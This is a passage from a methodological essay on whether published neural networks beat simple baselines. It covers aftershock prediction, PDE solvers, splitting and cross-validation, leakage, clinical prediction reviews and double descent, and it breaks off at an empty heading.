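Each $M$ is a score on the test data. The trivial predictor is a constant or a fixed rule with nothing to fit. A strength of 0 means the baseline is no better than the trivial predictor, and a strength of 1 means it matches the network. The formula also works for errors, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator change sign together.

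One of the tasks is to predict how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. The trivial predictor has a root mean squared error of 2.172, and the published network's is 0.864 lower, at 1.308. Suppose a baseline has an error of 1.40, which is 0.772 lower than the trivial predictor's. Its strength is then 0.772/0.864, or 89 per cent. Calculated from mean squared errors instead, its strength would be 92 per cent. If the trivial predictor is the training mean, this figure is also the baseline's out-of-sample R² divided by the network's.

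The choice of trivial predictor can matter far more than the choice of error measure. In a task on how chemicals change gene activity, the trivial predictor has a correlation of 0.862 with the outcomes and the network has 0.973. A baseline with a correlation of 0.92 would have a strength of 52 per cent if measured from the trivial predictor, but 95 per cent if measured from a correlation of zero.

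### Baselines written by a language model

Ellington and colleagues then tested how strong a quickly built baseline can be. They took 36 prediction tasks from articles on new deep learning methods, published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, they gave the language model Claude Opus 5 the training data and a description. The model could write one script, which had 30 minutes to run on four processors, with no internet access and no pretrained networks. It made five independent attempts at each task, and the result was the median of those that produced a score.

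The baseline matched or beat the published network on 12 of the 36 tasks. The median strength across all tasks was 95.5 per cent, but six tasks with a strength below 50 per cent pulled the mean down to 85.7 per cent. The inputs for all six were raw sequences, text descriptions of structures or atomic coordinates instead of ready-made columns of numbers. The baselines did well on several other tasks with such inputs, so input type does not fully explain the failures.

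These baselines were simple only in a loose sense. The prompt specified a "reasonable" model, and of the 157 scripts that produced a score, 85 used gradient-boosted trees and 47 used PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The study therefore shows that many published designs add little to what a conventional model can do in half an hour, but not that linear regression would have done as well. The other 23 of the 180 attempts crashed. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6 per cent and leaves the median unchanged.

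The model could also see the score it had to match in at least 23 of the 36 cases, because the task description included the published result. It had no access to the test outcomes, and an audit found no script that used the published score. In a further experiment on nine tasks, the researchers withheld these descriptions and masked scores in the text of the articles. Four of the nine tasks were also in the main set, and three of those gave the same result as before. On the fourth, which predicts finger forces from neural recordings, the baseline's strength fell from 101 to 15 per cent. The withheld description included an instruction to fit a separate model for each person and direction of movement, so most of the baseline's strength came from that instruction.

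The comparison is somewhat uncertain because Ellington and colleagues used the networks' published scores instead of rerunning the networks. For 13 tasks, they compared a score from a single split of the data with a figure that summarised several splits. Claude Opus 5's training data may also have included some of the datasets or articles. Every task came from a study with public data, so the results may not hold for research whose data nobody else can check.

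### Aftershocks and a single neuron

A well-known dispute over a missing baseline concerns earthquakes. DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, trained a network to predict which cells of a map around a large earthquake would have aftershocks. The network had 12 inputs describing changes in stress, six hidden layers of 50 units and 13,451 parameters. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress change, the usual physical criterion. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random cell with an aftershock above a random cell without one, so guessing scores 0.5.

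In *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, Mignan and Broccardo (2019) reproduced the network's result and then fitted logistic regressions to the same data. A two-parameter regression with one input, the logarithm of the summed absolute stress changes, matched the network's AUC of 0.85. A three-parameter regression that replaced stress with the distance from the rupture and the average slip of the fault had an AUC of 0.86. *Nature*, which had published the original study, printed their comment in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*.

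Seismologists already knew that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture, so a good domain rule was available as a baseline. *Forecasting aftershocks* (Mignan, 2019) also explains why the extra layers did not help. Deep networks do well on images because they can find patterns across neighbouring pixels, but this network received each map cell as a separate row of 12 numbers, which removed any such patterns.

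Brendan Meade, one of the original authors, replied that close approximation by a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019). The two sides agree that a simple model does about as well but disagree about what that implies. DeVries and colleagues did use the network to identify stress measures that forecast better than Coulomb stress, and that finding stands. However, Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same group had already reported an AUC of about 0.85 for those measures in 2017. The network did not improve on that baseline.

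### Faster solvers for differential equations

Some baselines are algorithms instead of regressions. Scientists use numerical methods to approximately solve the partial differential equations that describe the flow of air or water, and many researchers have trained networks to solve them faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 76 articles in which researchers claimed to beat a standard method on equations related to fluids, and judged that 60 of them (79 per cent) used a weak baseline.

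A speed comparison between a neural network and a standard numerical solver can have two faults. The first is to compare a network that gives rough answers with a highly accurate run of the solver. The solver would run faster if its user accepted a coarser answer, so this comparison exaggerates the network's speed. A fair test fixes either the accuracy or the running time and compares the other. The second fault is to choose a numerical method that is much slower than the best one for the equation.

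McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten articles with stronger baselines, and in seven of them the standard method did better than the network. One network went from 12 times faster than its baseline to at least 35 times slower. Another was still faster, but its speed-up shrank from about 1,000 times to 7. The ten articles were mostly highly cited ones on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. McGreivy and Hakim also relied on their own judgement of which numerical methods were efficient enough, although they explain their verdict on each article.

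### Were the losing networks badly tuned?

Researchers who report that a network lost to a simple model may have tuned the network carelessly, and the power-grid study gives good reason to take this objection seriously. On the OPF-Learn data, DeepOPF-V had almost exactly the same error as a baseline that predicts each node's average, and its results hardly varied across three training runs. It had probably learned to predict those averages whatever the demand. Linear regression explained 99.8 per cent of the variance from the same inputs, so the inputs contained the necessary information and the network had not learned to use it. A different learning rate or scaling of the data might have fixed this. The result is a reason to be wary of DeepOPF-V as trained, but it is weak evidence about what feed-forward networks can do on this problem.

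The objection that the network was poorly tuned is weaker when its score comes from its own developers, as it does for the 36 tasks, because they had good reason to tune it well. In the aftershock case, Mignan and Broccardo first matched the published AUC, so poor training cannot explain why a model with one neuron did as well. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more tuning might improve the autoencoder probes, but argue that the baselines should then get the same effort.

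Selective reporting may also hide more failures of networks than careless tuning creates. McGreivy and Hakim found only four articles in which a network did worse than the standard solver, and 76 that claimed the network did better, 61 of which gave the comparison in the abstract. They also randomly sampled 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, which are generally slower than standard methods at solving such equations. Only seven reported how the network's speed compared with a standard solver's.

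Before reporting that a network did worse than a linear regression, researchers can reproduce the network's published score on the original data and check that it beats a constant prediction on the new data. They can also connect the inputs directly to the output, alongside the hidden layers. If they give these connections the regression's coefficients and set the hidden layers' contribution to zero, training starts from the regression's predictions. They can then keep whichever version has the lowest validation error, including the starting one. If the network still does clearly worse than the regression on test data, it had the linear relationship from the start, but training added patterns that fit the validation data by chance and did not carry over to the test data.

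## Choosing how to split the data

A model's test error estimates its error only on new cases like those in the test set. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which of next year's patients will be readmitted within 90 days of discharge. If it trains a model on a random 80% of its past admissions and tests it on the rest, many test patients will also appear in the training data, and every test admission will have training admissions from the same month. But most of next year's patients won't be in the training data, and the wards may work differently by then. The split should therefore make the test data differ from the training data in the same ways that future cases will.

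### What training and test data still share

| Split | Held-out cases | Estimates error on | What may still connect the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rows drawn by chance | More rows from the same people, places and period | People, sites, sources, dates |
| Grouped | All rows from some patients, sites or sources | New patients, sites or sources of the same kind | The period, and any grouping the researcher ignored |
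| Time-ordered | Everything after a cut-off date | The period just after the training data | People and places that recur |
| External | Data from another place or team | One particular other setting | Definitions, equipment, sometimes the period |

A random split suits independent rows from a source that will stay the same, such as light bulbs from one production line. Few scientific datasets are like that. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but had images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. Splitting by patient would have removed the overlap. Protein data has the same problem, because members of a protein family resemble each other and a random split puts relatives in both sets.

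Splitting the data by group removes only the dependence between training and test sets that comes from sharing those groups. If the groups are patients, a model can still do better on new patients from the same hospitals by using the way each hospital produces its images. Models that detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays have failed at another for this reason. A researcher who wants to use the model at new hospitals has to hold out whole hospitals. If there are only five or six, the estimate of performance will be rough, however many patients each has.

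A time-ordered split uses earlier data for training and later data for testing, and forecasters usually repeat it with several cut-off dates. The hospital in the example should also exclude from the training set patients discharged in the 90 days before the cut-off, because on that date nobody would yet know whether they were coming back.

A stricter split is not always better. If a clinic will use a model to follow patients it already knows, the model can legitimately use their earlier visits, and a split by patient would make it look worse than it will be in use. Choosing a split is harder when nobody fully understands how the records in a dataset depend on one another, and Kapoor and Narayanan call this an unsolved problem in general.

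### Why near-duplicates favour flexible models

Overlap between training and test data can change which model performs better, because models differ in how much they can memorize. In an invented example, each of 1,000 patients makes five visits, and the outcome has a variance of 100. A linear relationship with the inputs accounts for 20 of this variance, fixed differences between patients that the inputs don't explain account for 60, and noise that changes from visit to visit accounts for the other 20. The inputs, such as height and date of birth, barely change between visits, so together they identify the patient.

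A linear regression with 20 inputs has far too few coefficients to store 1,000 personal levels, so its expected squared error is about 80 on either split. An extreme memoriser learns the straight-line relationship and also each patient's average deviation from it. If the test set holds one visit per patient, the memoriser trains on the other four, and its expected squared error is the new visit's noise plus the error of a four-visit average, or 20 + 20/4 = 25. For a new patient, it uses the deviation of the most similar-looking training patient. That deviation is irrelevant and adds its own variance, 60 + 20/5 = 64, to the 80, for a total of 144.

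| Expected squared error | Linear regression | Memoriser |
|---|---|---|
| One visit per patient held out | 80 | 25 |
| Whole patients held out | 80 | 144 |

A real network would fall somewhere between the two columns, depending on its regularisation. A linear model can also memorise if it has enough inputs, such as one for each patient. The ability to memorise depends on a model's effective degrees of freedom, and in most comparisons the network has more of them. Deleting exact duplicates would not help here, because the 5,000 rows may all be different.

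### Cross-validation, step by step

A single split can also make a model look better or worse than it is by chance, as the syllogism study showed. Reviewers of medical models count a single random split of a small dataset as a flaw. In *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2022) judged 84 per cent of 152 cancer models to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of faults in the analysis such as small samples and validation on such a split.

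In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the rows into k folds of about equal size. With five folds, the researcher fits the model on folds 2 to 5 and predicts fold 1, then fits it from scratch on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5 and predicts fold 2, and so on until every row has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The average error comes from models trained on four-fifths of the data, so it usually slightly overestimates the error of a final model trained on all the data. If some patients have more than one row, all of a patient's rows go into the same fold.

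Every step that learns from the data has to happen inside the cross-validation loop. In a dataset with 100 rows and 1,000 inputs of pure noise, the input that correlates best with the outcome over all the rows will have a correlation of about 0.33, positive or negative, by chance alone. If the researcher picks that input before making the folds, the held-out rows will have much the same correlation, and cross-validation will appear to show a relationship that doesn't exist. Picking the input again within each set of training folds removes this error. The same applies to rescaling inputs and filling in missing values.

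Researchers also use cross-validation to choose settings such as weight decay. The winning setting's score is then too good, for the same reason that a winning validation score is. Nested cross-validation separates choosing from scoring:

1. Set aside one of five outer folds.
2. Divide the remaining rows into five inner folds and cross-validate every candidate setting on them.
3. Refit the model with the best setting on all the remaining rows and predict the outer fold.
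4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds, then average the error over all rows.

Nested cross-validation with 20 settings, five outer folds and five inner folds takes 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 fits. The chosen setting may differ between outer folds, so the result estimates the error of the whole tuning and fitting procedure, not of one set of weights. To get a model to use, the researcher tunes once more on all the data, which takes another 101 fits. Running all these fits is easy for a regression but often takes too much computation for a large network, in which case the researcher has to use an untouched test set instead. The outer models share most of their training rows, which complicates any confidence interval for the error.

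### An R² of −0.88 from one yes-or-no input

Scoring the folds poorly can mislead researchers as badly as splitting the data poorly. Simmons (2026), in *Figuring Out Figure 1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, examined a published figure that made very simple psychology experiments look hopeless. In each of 15 samples, participants imagined having a ticket, either paid for or received free, to a football game on a freezing day, and rated from 1 to 9 how likely they were to go. The only predictor of the rating was whether the ticket was paid for. The median R² was 0.051 in sample but −0.128 under ten-fold cross-validation, where one sample of 113 people had an R² of −0.88.

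Overfitting, the original article's explanation for the shortfall, can be only slight in a regression with two coefficients and 102 training rows. By the formula for optimism, the regression's training error should understate its error on new outcomes by about 4 per cent of the noise variance. Most of the shortfall came from a single fold of 11 people, with an R² of −8.08. Their average rating was 8.73, compared with 6.91 in the training data, and most had answered 9. The software calculated R² by comparing the model with the fold's own mean, which nobody could have known in advance.

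The published figures for this fold are consistent with nine ratings of 9, one of 8 and one of 7. With those ratings, the total squared error is 4.2 for the fold's own mean, about 38 for the model and 40.5 for the training mean. The model's R² is about +0.06 when measured against the training mean, as Hawinkel and colleagues define it.

With three folds instead of ten, the sample's R² rose from −0.88 to 0.027, although each model had fewer rows to learn from. Averaging ten R² values also lets one unusual fold strongly affect the result. When Simmons pooled the predictions from all the folds before calculating R², the lowest value among the 15 samples was −0.15. A popular package for the programming language R errs in the opposite direction by reporting the squared correlation within each fold, which cannot be negative even if the predictions fall as the actual values rise. It is safer to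 add up the squared errors over all test cases and compare the total with the total from predicting the training mean.

The in-sample R² of 0.051 was also inflated, because it included only laboratories with a statistically significant result. The typical effect across all 36 laboratories in the replication project implies an R² of about 0.023, less than half as large.

### The best of fifty equal models

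When a researcher picks the model with the highest validation score, that score tends to overstate the model's accuracy. Suppose a researcher trains 50 variants of a network, all with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and scores them on 400 validation cases. Each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 50 scores will on average be 2.25 standard errors above the true accuracy. The winner will therefore appear to be about 84.5 per cent accurate, though it is no more accurate than the others.

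This bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.031 for 10 to 0.065 for 1,000. It matters most when more variants of one model have been tried than of the other. A regression with five penalty settings, also with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, would gain only 0.023 from selection, so the network would seem about two percentage points better even though their true accuracy is the same.

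In practice, the bias is usually smaller, because variants scored on the same cases make many of the same mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.75, the bias halves. With 4,000 validation cases and independent errors, it falls to 0.014. Choosing the highest score is still sensible when the variants differ, but the researcher needs fresh data or nested cross-validation to estimate how well the chosen model performs.

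### Test sets that everyone reuses

If choosing models by their test scores makes those scores unreliable, public benchmarks should have become unreliable years ago, since thousands of researchers have kept the designs that scored well on the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection methods as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

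The lower scores on the new test images don't fit the pattern expected from reuse, which makes a score too high even compared with fresh cases of exactly the same kind. If researchers had been tuning their designs to the old test images, improvements on the old set should have shrunk on the new one. Instead, each improvement on the old set went with a larger one on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Such a change in the cases themselves is a distribution shift, and it can lower the score of a model that nobody has ever tuned to the test set.

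Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests, splits its held-out data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on the first part throughout a contest, but their scores on the second, which stay hidden until the end, decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first part.

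These findings are reassuring about large test sets. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a model with 90 per cent accuracy has a standard error of only 0.003, so chance does little to inflate the best model's score. The findings do not justify choosing among 50 networks on the 400 cases in the earlier example and reporting the winning score.

### Leakage in published research

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collect, sample or prepare the data. They distinguish eight types of leakage.

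| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Presenting training accuracy as predictive accuracy |
| Joint pre-processing | Copying rare cases to balance the classes before splitting |
| Joint feature selection | Choosing inputs by their correlation with the outcome over all rows |
| Duplicates | The same record in the training and test sets |
| Illegitimate inputs | Using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure |
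| Temporal leakage | Training on data from after the test period |
| Dependent samples | Images of one patient in both sets |
| Biased test sample | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Their survey found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that had identified such errors in 294 papers. By May 2024, the running list in Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Among reviews that give both the number of papers examined and the number with errors, the share with errors ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging.

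The totals are a poor guide to how common leakage is across science. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. But they counted only reviews that found errors, and their broad definition of leakage includes biased test samples, which many researchers would call a sampling problem. The list also includes 48 clinical studies whose validation the original reviewers described as biased or merely unclear.

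### Forecasting civil wars

The survey doesn't show whether leakage changes which model predicts best, so Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on predicting civil war. Several political scientists had reported that random forests and AdaBoost, two ways of combining decision trees, far outperformed logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a train-test split and shared their complete data and code. Four of the 12 had leakage, and only those four claimed that the complex models did better.

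In one of the four papers, the researchers filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two other papers wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values. If the method for filling in values uses the outcome, a filled-in value for national income partly depends on whether war broke out, and a flexible model can use that information in the test set. The fourth paper used inputs that were stand-ins for the outcome.

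After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four papers. In the fourth, the difference in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The regressions were decades-old models that political scientists designed to explain past wars, so they were not especially strong baselines. Leakage affected the regressions too, but the complex models overfitted the spurious patterns more easily.

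If four errors had been distributed at random among the 12 papers, the probability that they would fall in exactly those four is 1 in 495. The match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, though the reviewers may have looked harder at papers with surprising claims. None of the leading models was a neural network, so the case is not a direct test of networks, but it is relevant because leaked data can inflate their results in the same way.

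### Detecting health misinformation

Sikosana (2026) does include networks in *Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?*, which trained classifiers to separate false from reliable texts about COVID-19 in two collections, after removing exact duplicates that could have appeared on both sides of the split. The five networks read each text as a sequence of words, and an ensemble averaged their predicted probabilities. The linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, used weighted counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. The scores below are macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then averages the two classes.

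| Model | COVID19-FNIR | CONSTRAINT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 0.9957 | 0.9169 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.9963 | 0.9272 |
| Logistic regression | 0.9966 | 0.9518 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.9966 | 0.9574 |

On COVID19-FNIR, the ensemble and the linear models are almost equally accurate, differing by the equivalent of a third of one text in a test set of 1,088. On CONSTRAINT, the support vector machine misclassified about 91 of 2,140 test texts and the ensemble about 155. That difference is too large for the networks' random starting weights to explain.

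The networks had several disadvantages, however. They trained for only two passes through the data and, unlike pretrained models, started with no knowledge of the language. They also had no access to the strings of letters, which help with hashtags and misspellings. On CONSTRAINT, the linear models learned from the training and validation texts together, a third more texts than the networks learned from. The result shows that a linear model is a serious competitor on short texts, but not that it would beat a well-trained network.

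Removing exact duplicates also leaves paraphrases and each source's style in the data. In COVID19-FNIR, the false texts come from fact-checking websites and the reliable ones from verified news publishers, so a model can score well by recognising who wrote a text. Holding out whole websites and publishers would help only partly, because fact-checkers tend to write alike. A better test would be to use false and reliable texts from the same sources, or to train a model on one collection and test it on the other, which Sikosana left for later work.

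### Clinical prediction

Medicine has by far the most direct comparisons. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, gathered 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine-learning models from articles published in 2016 and 2017. They rated a comparison at low risk of bias only if the validation was sound and both models were treated equally in the choice of predictors, prior selection of variables, handling of continuous inputs and correction for rare outcomes. They measured the difference in AUC between the two models on the logit scale, ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)). The last column shows what this difference means for a regression with an AUC of 0.75.

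| Comparisons | Number | Machine learning's advantage in logit(AUC), with 95% interval | Machine learning's AUC if regression has 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk of bias | 145 | 0.00 (−0.18 to 0.18) | 0.75 (0.71 to 0.78) |
| High risk of bias | 137 | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.81 (0.79 to 0.83) |
| All | 282 | 0.25 (0.12 to 0.38) | 0.79 (0.77 to 0.81) |

The apparent advantage appears only in the comparisons at high risk of bias. Leakage probably contributes to it, because the most common problem was unsound or unclear validation, and typical faults were tuning models or selecting variables on all the data. But leakage may not explain all of it, because the high-risk group also includes comparisons that treated the models unequally and some whose only fault was poor reporting, and the two groups cover different diseases and datasets.

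Machine learning could still help in some cases, even with an average advantage of zero. The interval includes an advantage of about 0.03 in AUC, and the average includes single decision trees, which did worse than the other methods. But the regressions could have been better too, since only seven of the 71 studies clearly checked for curved relationships. Networks appeared in 26 studies, 22 of which used a single hidden layer, so the review provides little evidence about deep networks.

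In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) later found the same weaknesses. They rated 148 of 171 analyses from 2018 and 2019 at high risk of bias, and found that overfitting had not been dealt with properly in 59 of the 152 models they examined.

*Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large review, covers 90 studies of preterm birth, stillbirth and babies small for their gestational age. About half of the studies used neural networks. In the 48 studies with an AUC for both machine learning and regression, the best machine-learning model had a median advantage over the best regression of 0.01 for preterm birth and for small babies, and 0.02 for stillbirth. Only the stillbirth advantage was statistically significant, and it came from few studies. An exploratory pooled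 analysis found a significant advantage of 0.03 for preterm birth, but results varied greatly between studies.

Differences of this size could come from selection alone. Of the 1,439 models in the review, 1,163 used machine learning, so studies often chose their best machine-learning model from several but tried fewer regression models. The reviewers also judged every study's evaluation to be at high risk of bias. Some models used birth weight or the method of delivery, which are known too late for anyone to act on the prediction.

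Results were more encouraging in seven studies of preterm birth that tested their models on external data. The median AUC was 0.76, about the same as during development, but four of the seven studies used later data from the same site, which is a much easier test than using data from a new hospital.

Reviews of narrower questions mostly agree, but not entirely. *Comparing logistic regression and machine learning for obesity risk prediction* (2025) reports pooled AUCs of 0.76 for machine learning and 0.75 for regression. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach-cancer surgery, favors machine learning, with AUCs of 0.85 against 0.78 for regression on external data. That comparison includes only two machine-learning studies, and their patients were different from those in the regression studies.

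Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, attribute the lack of a clear winner to the data. Clinical tables tend to be small and noisy, with few predictors whose effects are close to linear, which suits logistic regression. They consider machine learning clearly better on medical images and free text.

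## Number of features, parameters and training examples

Logistic regression does well on tabular clinical datasets partly because they are small. But even linear regression needs enough training examples to estimate its coefficients. For least squares, a formula gives the test error for any ratio of features to training examples, and it also reproduces some behaviour that once seemed unique to neural networks.

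### Error and the ratio of inputs to rows

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the error of least squares for large datasets with $p$ inputs and $n$ rows. In their simplest case, the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true relationship is linear. Let $\gamma = p/n$, let $\sigma^2$ be the noise variance, and let $r^2$ be the signal strength, which is the variance in the outcome that the inputs truly explain. The excess error is the expected squared error on new cases minus $\sigma^2$, which no model can avoid:

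$$\text{excess error} \to \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } \gamma < 1 \\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \dfrac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1} & \text{if } \gamma > 1 \end{cases}$$

With more inputs than rows, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. The second line is for the minimum-norm fit, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most networks, also reaches this fit if every coefficient starts at zero.

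The table gives the excess error for a noise variance of 1. Tuned ridge is ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

| Inputs per row (γ) | Least squares, r² = 1 | Tuned ridge, r² = 1 | Least squares, r² = 4 | Tuned ridge, r² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 0.59 | 9.00 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 3.00 | 2.56 |
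| 10 | 1.01 | 0.95 | 3.71 | 3.69 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The out-of-sample error of least squares rises without limit as the number of inputs approaches the number of rows, then falls again as more inputs are added, a pattern called double descent. When the signal is only as strong as the noise, this second descent never brings the error below that of always predicting zero. The error only approaches that level, because the minimum-norm coefficients shrink towards zero as inputs are added. At this signal strength, least squares beats always predicting zero only when it has fewer than half as many inputs as rows.

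With $r^2 = 4$, the minimum-norm fit beats the benchmark once there are more than four inputs for every three rows. It does best at two inputs per row, where its excess error is 3 and its out-of-sample R² is 0.20. The true function would have an R² of 0.80, and least squares with one input for every ten rows has 0.78.

These figures hold the total signal fixed, so the extra inputs bring no new information. In practice, an added input usually brings some. Hastie and colleagues also cover regressions that leave out some relevant inputs. If $u$ is the variance due to the omitted inputs, and $\gamma$ is below 1, their result simplifies to an expected test error, noise included, of

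$$\frac{\sigma^2 + u}{1-\gamma}$$

Adding an independent input to a model that has $p$ inputs and is fitted to $n$ rows lowers the test error only if the new input explains more than about $1/(n-p)$ of the variance that the model leaves unexplained. With 100 rows, the eleventh input has to explain more than 1.1 per cent of that variance, and the ninety-first more than 10 per cent.

### The peak and how a ridge penalty removes it

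A small example shows where the peak comes from. Suppose two inputs have no effect on the outcome, and a regression is fitted to two rows of training data. The inputs are 1 and 1.0 in the first row and 1 and 1.1 in the second, and the outcomes are pure noise, 0.5 and −0.5. Only the coefficients 10.5 and −10 fit both rows exactly. For a new case with inputs 1 and 2, the regression predicts −9.5, although the true average is zero. The second input varied by only 0.1 in training while the outcome varied by 1, so an exact fit required a large coefficient.

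With a third irrelevant input, equal to 1 in the first row and −1 in the second, many exact fits exist. The minimum-norm fit has a coefficient of about 0.5 on the third input and coefficients near zero on the others. If the new case has a third input of 1, the prediction is about 0.5 instead of −9.5. The extra input reduces the error because it lets the regression fit the noise with smaller coefficients.

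*Double Descent Demystified*, a blog post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, traces the peak in test error to three conditions that must occur together: the training inputs vary very little in some direction, new cases vary more in that direction, and even the best linear model leaves some error in the training outcomes. The first condition is most likely when the number of inputs is close to the number of training rows. The post demonstrates the peak on real datasets of house prices, diabetes and life expectancy, and shows that it shrinks or disappears when any one condition is absent.

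A ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients directly. In the setting of the table, the best penalty is proportional to $\sigma^2\gamma/r^2$, so it increases with the noise and with the number of inputs per row. At 0.9 inputs per row and $r^2 = 1$, it cuts the excess error from 9 to 0.59. The best penalty isn't known in advance, but Hastie and colleagues prove that a penalty chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation does equally well in large samples. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves for certain linear models that with the best penalty, test error never rises as the sample or the model grows. Its experiments suggest that a well-chosen penalty also reduces double descent in networks.

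The best number of inputs depends on how much signal the later ones add. Suppose the total signal is 5, the noise variance is 1, and the share of the signal that the model misses falls in proportion to $1/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the number of inputs per row. The formulas of Hastie and colleagues then give the unpenalised fit a lowest excess error of about 4.6, at between five and six inputs per row. With fewer inputs than rows, its excess error is never below 5, which is the excess error from predicting zero. Tuned ridge reaches about 4.2 with between one and two inputs per row. So using more inputs than rows can be the right choice, but the ridge penalty still improves on an exact fit.

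Using many inputs is easiest to justify when they are all noisy measurements of a few hidden factors, as when hundreds of test questions measure a handful of skills. Each new input helps average out the measurement noise. In the example Hastie and colleagues analyse, error keeps falling even after inputs outnumber rows. With very many inputs, the best ridge penalty in that example is close to zero because the measurement noise already acts like a penalty. A researcher should therefore ask whether new inputs repeat a common signal or are mostly unrelated to the outcome before worrying about their number.

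### Double descent in networks

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named double descent and showed it in several kinds of model. In one experiment, they fitted regressions on random transformations of the pixels in 10,000 images of handwritten digits. As they added transformations, test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 transformations, where the model had no predictive ability. With still more transformations, the error fell below its earlier minimum.

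They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digit images. A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs to fit for each image, so they expected test error to peak near 40,000 parameters, and it did. With 784 pixels as inputs, a network of that size has about 50 hidden units. For a single numerical outcome, the range where test error peaks starts at roughly one parameter per row. A network with 705 parameters might therefore do worst when it has about 700 rows to learn from and nothing restrains its training, but this is only a rough guide because parameter counts can mislead.

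Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to smoothness. When a model can only just fit every training case, its predictions between those cases are largely fixed. A larger model can fit the same cases in many ways, and common training methods seem more likely to produce smooth fits. In an illustration with ten data points, the fitted curve from 4,000 random ReLU units was visibly smoother than the one from 40, and the scaled size of its coefficients was 159, compared with 695 for the smaller model.

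The peak also depends on how researchers train the network. *Deep Double Descent*, a 2019 paper by Preetum Nakkiran and others, introduced a measure called effective model complexity, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) also discusses. This measure is the largest number of training cases that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. The hypothesis is that test error may peak when this number is close to the number of cases available. Longer training raises the number, and stronger regularisation lowers it. Consistent with the hypothesis, Nakkiran and others found double descent with model size, training time, sample size and regularisation strength, as *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) recounts.

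Double descent with sample size means that more data can make predictions worse. Under the least-squares formula, with 100 inputs and signal and noise both equal to 1, the excess error is 1.5 with 50 rows, 9.1 with 90 rows and 0.11 with 1,000 rows. A researcher who sees an unpenalised model get worse as data are added should check whether the number of rows is passing this peak in error, and try a penalty, before looking for faults in the new data.

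The double descent peak seldom appears in networks tuned for practical use. Belkin and colleagues explain that regularisation can hide it by stopping the model from fitting the data exactly, and that uneven training results can also hide it. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that researchers should no longer expect double descent under appropriate regularisation. They suggest this is why it is generally absent from studies of how error changes with the size of language and image models.

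### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

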